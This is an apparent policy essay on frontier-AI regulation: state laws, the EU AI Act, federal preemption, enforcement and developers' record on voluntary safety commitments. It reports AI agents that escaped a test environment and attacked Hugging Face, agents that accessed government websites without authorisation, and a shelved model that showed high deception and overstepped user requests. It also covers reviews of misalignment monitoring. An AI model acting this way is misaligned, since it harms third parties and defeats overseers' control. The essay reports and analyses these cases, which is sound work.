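John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three state laws, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

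New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has since enacted S.B. 315. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and sees a consensus forming around published frameworks.

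The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says that many developers will probably follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. That is plausible for documents, since writing one framework for every state is easier than writing three. It also means that developers would have little reason to stop publishing their frameworks if California alone repealed its law.

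The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring some of the safety work itself. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to do this and includes a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the act's duties and show in some other way that they do.

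These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have two extra years to comply for models that were already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to €600 million, far more than any single violation could cost it in California. An American repeal or preemption bill cannot lift these duties for models sold in Europe.

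### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that each company should have: internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

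On 3 December, the companies and the White House set dates for these steps. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

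The accord is the clearest American commitment to outside auditing, but it creates no legal duty and carries no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It still goes further on outside review than SB 53, which does not require developers to hire an outside reviewer.

California might still be able to enforce parts of the voluntary promises. If a developer writes its new auditor into its framework, SB 53 requires it to follow that framework. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that announced an audit it hadn't commissioned could face a penalty. If Congress overrode SB 53, California would lose this way of enforcing the voluntary promises too. The Federal Trade Commission could still act against a company that misled consumers, as it did with Privacy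 Shield.

### Preemption by Congress

Three federal proposals from 2026 would affect the state laws. None had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Latest known step | Effect on state law | What it would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | House draft, 4 June | Three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Audits of leading developers twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in the House, 23 July | Uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules | Risk-management frameworks, model cards, independent audits and incident reports, depending on a developer's size |
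| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September | Override of state AI laws | A duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June draft. House Democrats still rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. Trahan also sponsored it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the negotiators'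 draft terms behind the Senate plan.

All three proposals would limit state law and add new federal duties. The two House bills would require outside audits, which SB 53 leaves to the developer. If Congress passed either bill as proposed, it would override the state laws but leave developers with less freedom over auditing than they have now.

Negotiators could keep the override of state law but weaken the federal duties meant to replace it. An override could also take effect the day a bill becomes law, while a federal agency still needed months or years to write rules and approve auditors. Until the agency finished, developers would have no duty under American law to follow a framework.

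The wording of the federal law would also decide which parts of SB 53 survived, because the act gives way only "to the extent" that federal law preempts it. The June draft covered state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A court might decide that this wording removed the framework duty but not the protection for whistleblowers, which is part of California's labour code. For incident reports, SB 53 already lets California designate an equivalent or stricter federal standard, which developers can follow to meet the state's duty.

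All three proposals will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but sees a chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight. Congress could make that standard a minimum, which would leave states free to demand more and would not end any state duty. Trump would still have to sign it, unless two-thirds of both chambers overrode a veto, and his administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. A federal override of state laws with nothing in their place therefore looks less likely than it did in the summer, but so does a quick federal replacement.

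### Repeal and court challenges

California's legislature could repeal SB 53, or more quietly release some developers from its requirements by changing the act's definitions. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". Raising the computing threshold would free some companies from every duty in the act, and raising the revenue threshold would free others from the duty to have a framework. The legislature could also use these reviews to extend the act to more companies.

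Opponents of state AI laws also have constitutional arguments. One rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, which stops states from placing excessive burdens on interstate trade. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argues that many state AI bills risk violating it because they impose costs far beyond the state's borders that outweigh the local benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy work at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and wrote the paper before California enacted SB 53. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

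The argument looks weak against SB 53 as enacted. Publishing a framework costs very little for a company with $500 million in revenue, and the harms the act is meant to prevent could easily occur in California. In 2023 the Supreme Court also rejected a similar challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

A free-speech challenge might do better, because much of SB 53 requires companies to publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. Describing one's own safety tests is less politically charged than defining hate speech, so a court could easily treat SB 53 differently. SB 53 is also severable, meaning that its other provisions stand if a court strikes one down. A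 ruling against compulsory publication could therefore leave the confidential incident reports and the whistleblower rules in force.

### Enforcement so far

In August 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI, though not obviously under SB 53, over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. He served the company with a subpoena at the end of September while monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice (2026), *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). He also said that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*).

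On 16 November, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco, Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI missed earlier signs that agents had escaped their test environment and, by OpenAI's own account, learned of the attack only from Hugging Face.

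The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Unfair-competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so prosecutors could still use a breach of SB 53 to help prove their case. But the attack may not have been a reportable incident under the act. Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the deception category would require evidence that the models had deceived OpenAI itself. The act's framework duty might fit better, if OpenAI's framework promised more containment than the company provided.

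Both of the laws on the title page are much older than SB 53 and would survive its repeal. Developers would still face some legal risk, much as Washington's employers did under their general duty. If Congress preempted state law, the remaining risk would depend on the wording of the federal statute, which might override either only laws written specifically for AI or a much wider range of claims.

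The Attorney General, an elected official, could end SB 53's penalties in practice by bringing no cases, without a vote or court ruling. No one else can seek the penalties instead, including rival companies and members of the public. Outsiders might not notice for some time, because incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from California's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from January 2027.

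## What AI developers have done with commitments nobody enforced

When SB 53 took effect, AI developers had been making safety promises to governments and the public for about two and a half years, and most of those promises carried no penalty if broken. Their record in that period is the most direct evidence of how they might behave without the law. They have also had one requirement lifted, a federal reporting duty that lasted less than fifteen months.

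### The revoked executive order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to notify the Department of Commerce when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that SB 53 later adopted. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

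The revocation of the order is a poor test of whether safety practices persist. Probably very few models exceeded the threshold while the order was in force, and the department never finished its proposed rule requiring quarterly reports. The reports were also confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any developer kept sending them. Evidence of whether practices continued is also missing for the chemical-security programme after it lapsed.

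Government testing continued after the order ended, under agreements that didn't depend on it. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum giving the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, direct access to their models to assess risks. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and that September both companies described joint tests in which government experts had found weaknesses in their systems.

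These agreements were voluntary from the start, so they show little about what companies do when a duty ends. But the contrast with the reporting duty fits the earlier cases. A developer benefits from a test because specialists find flaws it can fix, whereas a notice about a training run, like a hospital's weekly bed count, mainly benefits the government that receives it.

### Promises to the White House

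In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect their model weights and publish reports on capabilities and safety. The White House set up no way to check whether they kept these promises. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, he left the commitments in place.

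Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, met 13%.

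| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information about risks through a forum | 7 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
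| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

The best-kept commitments took little effort or help to sell the product. Every developer describes what its model can do, and Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards this. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Protecting model weights was the worst-kept commitment, with an average score of about 17% and no evidence from 11 companies. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the company scores it reports imply the lower figure.) Rewarding outsiders who find flaws had the second-lowest average, 34%. Watermarking AI-generated sound and images had the highest, 92%, but half the companies made no models that generate either and mostly passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84%.

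This looks like the pattern the compliance inequality predicts, but the scores measure what companies disclosed, which isn't always what they did. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a developer has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights, so some of the zeros for security probably went to companies that had safeguards but didn't disclose them. The scoring was generous on vaguer promises. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

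There is also no baseline for what the companies did before they made the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The members may have taken the promises more seriously or already been doing most of what they promised. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign were those whose existing business practices best fitted the commitments. If so, a high score is weak evidence that a promise changed anything.

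### The Seoul frameworks

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable without safeguards. In extreme cases, the company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed. Eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had published no framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

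Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such a document before the summit. The number rose from three to 12 out of 20 in about eighteen months, while no American law required one. Some of the nine newcomers may have been preparing for the EU's code of practice, which was already in draft by the end of 2024. But a public promise with a deadline and an obvious test of whether a company had kept it probably had some effect, at least on companies that cared about their standing with Western governments.

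It is much harder to tell what the frameworks commit anyone to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at one of its peers would score 54%, three times the median, so the industry's youth doesn't explain why most companies scored so far below that level.

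Stelling and colleagues also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, from May 2025, similarly found that it often remained unclear whether companies followed their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

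Several companies released models before publishing safety reports on them, or without publishing any. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and its model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Around the same time, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

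OpenAI could use the wording of its promises to defend its decision on GPT-4.1. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, and GPT-4.1 wasn't OpenAI's most capable model. A company can often avoid breaking a promise if it decides which of its products the promise covers. SB 53's computing threshold removes some of that discretion.

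### How developers rewrote their own frameworks

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. Under the new text, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." This puts the competition argument from the valve example into a safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

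Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for disinformation under the framework. On disinformation, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools in political campaigns. The four conditions are stricter than a simple promise to match competitors, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them. The same revision also clarified some duties. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, a distinction that became important in 2026.

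Anthropic made a larger change. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards at each higher level of capability. Anthropic said at the time, as quoted by PC Gamer, that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry.

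Anthropic gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. And one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards for more capable models alone. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that the highest of its five levels of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have made these safeguards easy to meet by defining them loosely, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

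An executive told TIME, in remarks that Semafor repeated, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

Mowshowitz, in the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the rewrite as simply a broken promise, and that some had concluded that no AI developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Its critics reply that the policy read as a firm promise and that Anthropic let people take it for one. Both points seem right to me as descriptions of the documents. Anyone who relied on the pause commitment in 2023 was relying on something the company could remove by itself.

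GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. The company kept running the classifiers it had used since May 2025, which are programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. It had already found that it could afford them. The promise it withdrew covered future safeguards whose cost was unknown and possibly enormous, and it withdrew that promise before it had to pay for them.

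Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a safety roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets and not "hard commitments", and with Risk Reports every three to six months. It has kept adjusting the policy since. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for two dangers, automating AI research and developing novel biological and chemical weapons. An update can clarify a threshold as well as loosen it, but Anthropic is setting the thresholds that it is itself approaching.

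The argument resumed in October 2026, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of criticisms that included the new policy. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed safety measures that had cost the company money over the past year, including strict biological safeguards and its support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. He has an interest in giving that account, but a company that cared only about short-term profit would be unlikely to lobby for a law that exposed it to fines.

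### The pauses and the shelved model

Developers took their most expensive precautions in the second half of 2026, after their own models had caused trouble. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's tighter safeguards to the July attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

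In late September OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

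Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic also slowed some of its reinforcement learning to improve safety. In October the company suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

Probably no law required these steps. SB 53 requires a developer to halt training only if the developer committed to doing so in its framework. OpenAI's framework for complying with SB 53 applies to models it has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. A model still in training is mostly not covered, though one that escapes its test environment might be. The closest thing to a rule was OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, which calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold. The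 EU's duty to reduce systemic risks covers risks that arise during development. A pause is one way to meet that duty, but EU law doesn't require one.

In this case, a voluntary if-then commitment seems to have worked roughly as its designers intended. But OpenAI was also under heavy pressure. California's Attorney General had announced an investigation in August, and the day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington, the company confirmed that it was shelving the model. It also had commercial reasons to shelve the model. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that deceives them or ignores the limits of its task, so this kind of safety has more private benefit than a filter that blocks questions about pathogens.

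The September pause lasted less than two weeks, ending on 1 October, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. These events show that a leading developer will accept a delay of some weeks after a serious incident, but not whether it would accept six months, or any delay at all if a rival were about to overtake it and nothing had yet gone wrong.

Some of the new precautions look more durable than a pause. In November OpenAI described safeguards for research, internal use and public release. It now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally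 the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those nuclear operators prepare. OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic offered Risk Reports, among other things, when it gave up the pause commitment, so it matters whether they hold up under outside review. The law doesn't require such review, and Anthropic said in February that its own policy didn't yet require it for its current models, but it invited reviewers anyway. In May, METR (2026) found that the first report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

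In its 186-page August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A survey measuring whether safety practices persist could miss such a gap. If asked during those eleven months whether it used classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, Anthropic would have said yes in good faith.

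Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

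The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage and did neither, which is to its credit given how critical the review was. But a company with a veto can block a harsher review, and the public might never learn of it.

METR had much deeper access for its next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). In a companion review, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models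 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. Cotra warns that reviews of this kind are limited at present. Accountants auditing a small British company know what correct accounts look like, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

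### Separating voluntary from required conduct

Since January 2026 it has been much harder to tell what developers do by choice. A company that publishes its framework or reports on a new model may do so because it believes in the practice, because SB 53 requires it, or both. Separate compliance frameworks make this a little easier to tell. OpenAI published one in May 2026, and Anthropic has one too. Calvin complained that Anthropic's has no binding provisions on models used inside the company, so anything a developer does about internal models beyond its compliance document is more likely to be voluntary.

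But even conduct that no law requires may depend on the law. A developer that invites METR in may hope to prevent stricter rules, or want something to show the Attorney General if a model causes harm. Rosenkopf's point about self-regulation applies here, since a company has less to gain from such voluntary steps once the threat of regulation has gone. OpenAI has promised to build industry standards "with or without government support", but it made that promise while legislators were still negotiating over federal rules.

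The end of 2024, when Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, is already out of date as a baseline, even though neither SB 53 nor the EU's duties for these models applied then. Models in 2024 did not break into other companies' systems for days at a time, and the incidents of 2026 would have led developers to improve their containment even without SB 53. If California repealed the law in 2027 and developers still trained their models offline, that would be weak evidence that it had created a lasting habit. Smaller developers, which SB 53 mostly exempts, don't make a good comparison group either, because few of them train models that pose the same risks.

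SB 53 may also have weakened an earlier promise. The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. A developer could argue that its promise on the subjects SB 53 covers ended when the law took effect on 1 January 2026, and that repealing the law would not restore the promise.

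## Which parts of a frontier AI safety framework would survive repeal or non-enforcement

If SB 53 and the similar state laws disappeared, American developers would probably keep guarding their model weights, because the weights are among their most valuable property, but would probably stop sending incident reports to American authorities. The rest of a safety framework is harder to predict. No legislature has yet repealed a law of this kind, so any forecast has to rely on evidence from other industries, what developers have done so far, and who else might insist on a practice.

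### Would frameworks last without the law?

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it warned that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Shortly before the law took effect, it added that developers would no longer be able to abandon these commitments quietly as competition intensified.

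In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), has since described pressures that don't depend on any law, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He reports that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This differs from the earlier cases, since slaughterhouses seldom lose their best engineers to competitors with safer equipment.

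The argument works best for practices that job candidates can see. A candidate can read a published framework but can't tell whether the last round of tests took four weeks or two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also suspects that some candidates praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much it matters.

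Critics think competition is the stronger force. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that developers revise their commitments unilaterally, without answering to any outside body, and have a market incentive to weaken their standards whenever a rival does. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, applies much the same reasoning to the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the commitment and $965 billion by June 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*), so a month's pause would have cost it far more.

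Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and also wants legislation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the race and concludes that the public shouldn't trust the industry to police itself. They disagree mostly about how far the public can rely on voluntary steps until legislation passes.

### What insurers, customers and governments demand

Insurers could in principle take over some of the regulator's work. LawAI, a legal research group, gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next to it. Its owner has little reason to consider that benefit, but an insurer covering the whole neighbourhood gains from every house that doesn't burn. Something similar happened with cyber insurance in the 2010s. Insurers grew nervous about attacks they couldn't price, and precautions such as multi-factor authentication became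 standard, according to Tech Policy Press.

Insurers have mostly been backing away from AI. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* describes insurers adding AI exclusions to several kinds of policy ahead of 2026 renewals, which may leave a business with no policy that fully covers a loss. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build a proper market for AI insurance. The demands insurers do make fall mainly on businesses that use AI. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* had begun to see insurers ask for human review of AI-assisted messages to clients and for logs of AI outputs. Neither requirement would make a developer test whether its next model could help someone make biological weapons.

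Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Insurers have little reason to inspect for losses they won't be paying. A developer without insurance does bear more of the cost itself, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers are too poor to pay damages. That seems right for an incident near SB 53's $1 billion threshold, since Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. The 2025 paper also points out that courts would struggle to determine which developer caused a harm that arose from many AI systems interacting.

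One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, suggested that developers form a mutual insurer, which they would own as policyholders, and use it to police one another. This would resemble the institute that American nuclear operators founded after Three Mile Island, though a federal regulator backed that institute.

Developers would probably keep their security assessments and certifications after a repeal because these help them sell to business customers, who ask mostly about their own data. Anthropic, for example, hires independent assessors to test its cybersecurity, makes their attestations available to customers, and holds certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certification shows that a company has a system for handling risks, but not that a particular model is safe.

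Customers can also push back against safety restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic faced a backlash for quietly downgrading certain requests to its most capable model on national-security grounds, and promised to tell users when it did so. Days later it disabled two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the White House banned foreign nationals from using them. The suspension frustrated cybersecurity and technology firms that relied on the models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

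That episode also shows how much power the federal government has without SB 53. It used export controls to take the two models off the market, then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before they returned (Fortune, 2026). Its standing arrangements are looser. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, an order that June asked developers to submit models for voluntary review 30 days before release, while an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. In August, officials discussed an evaluation framework with several developers but declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such a technology through "secret, voluntary rules".

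Governments could also require safety practices as buyers, much as the Department of Agriculture rejects beef for schools if it contains Salmonella. A contract can require tests and outside review even if no statute does. But the federal government's most visible demands in 2026 came through export controls and voluntary review, both of which officials can relax without a vote.

Investors are a newer source of pressure. A prospectus carries legal liability, as The State of AI points out, so a listed developer has to be more careful than a private one about how it describes its risks. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look for disclosures about safety incidents, testing and monitoring. This disclosure duty would outlast SB 53, but it protects shareholders, who lose money only from harms the company has to pay for.

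### A forecast for each practice

The table forecasts what five large American developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) would be doing two years after the state laws end, assuming that nothing replaces those laws in the United States and the EU's rules stay in force. "Kept" means that at least four of them carry out the practice about as thoroughly as before the repeal. "Dropped" means that at least three have stopped, and "thinned" covers everything in between. Each percentage is the estimated chance of the listed outcome. The forecasts are inferences, and the percentages are judgments made without a statistical model.

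| Practice | Serves the developer's own interest? | Cost | Slows release? | Can outsiders see it? | Who else would demand it? | Forecast (confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Partly, since they also show what the product can do | Recurring, and rising with capability | Yes | Only the published results | EU, federal reviewers | Kept (60%) |
| Safeguards against misuse | Partly, but they annoy some customers | Recurring | Sometimes | Partly, by probing the model | EU, courts, White House | Kept (55%) |
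| Security of model weights | Yes | Partly sunk | Little | Hardly | EU, White House, business customers | Kept (85%) |
| Monitoring of models in internal use | Partly | Recurring | It can slow research | Hardly | EU in part | Kept (55%) |
| Published frameworks and model reports | Somewhat, for recruiting and sales | Recurring but low | Slightly | Yes | EU, investors | Thinned (65%) |
| Incident reports to American authorities | No | Recurring but low, plus legal risk | No | No | Investors, for the largest incidents | Dropped (65%) |
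| Outside review | Partly, since it finds flaws and adds credibility | Recurring | Sometimes | If the reviewer can publish | EU in part, White House accord | Thinned (55%) |
| Promises to delay or stop | Rarely | Lost time on each model | Yes | The promise, though not always the conduct | Nobody consistently | Thinned (65%) |

Developers were already doing much of this before SB 53, so the law often produced little gain to keep. A forecast of "kept" therefore doesn't mean that the law had a lasting effect. Reports to California's emergency office are an exception, because the office received none before the law. If those reports stopped, the share of the gain kept would be 0.

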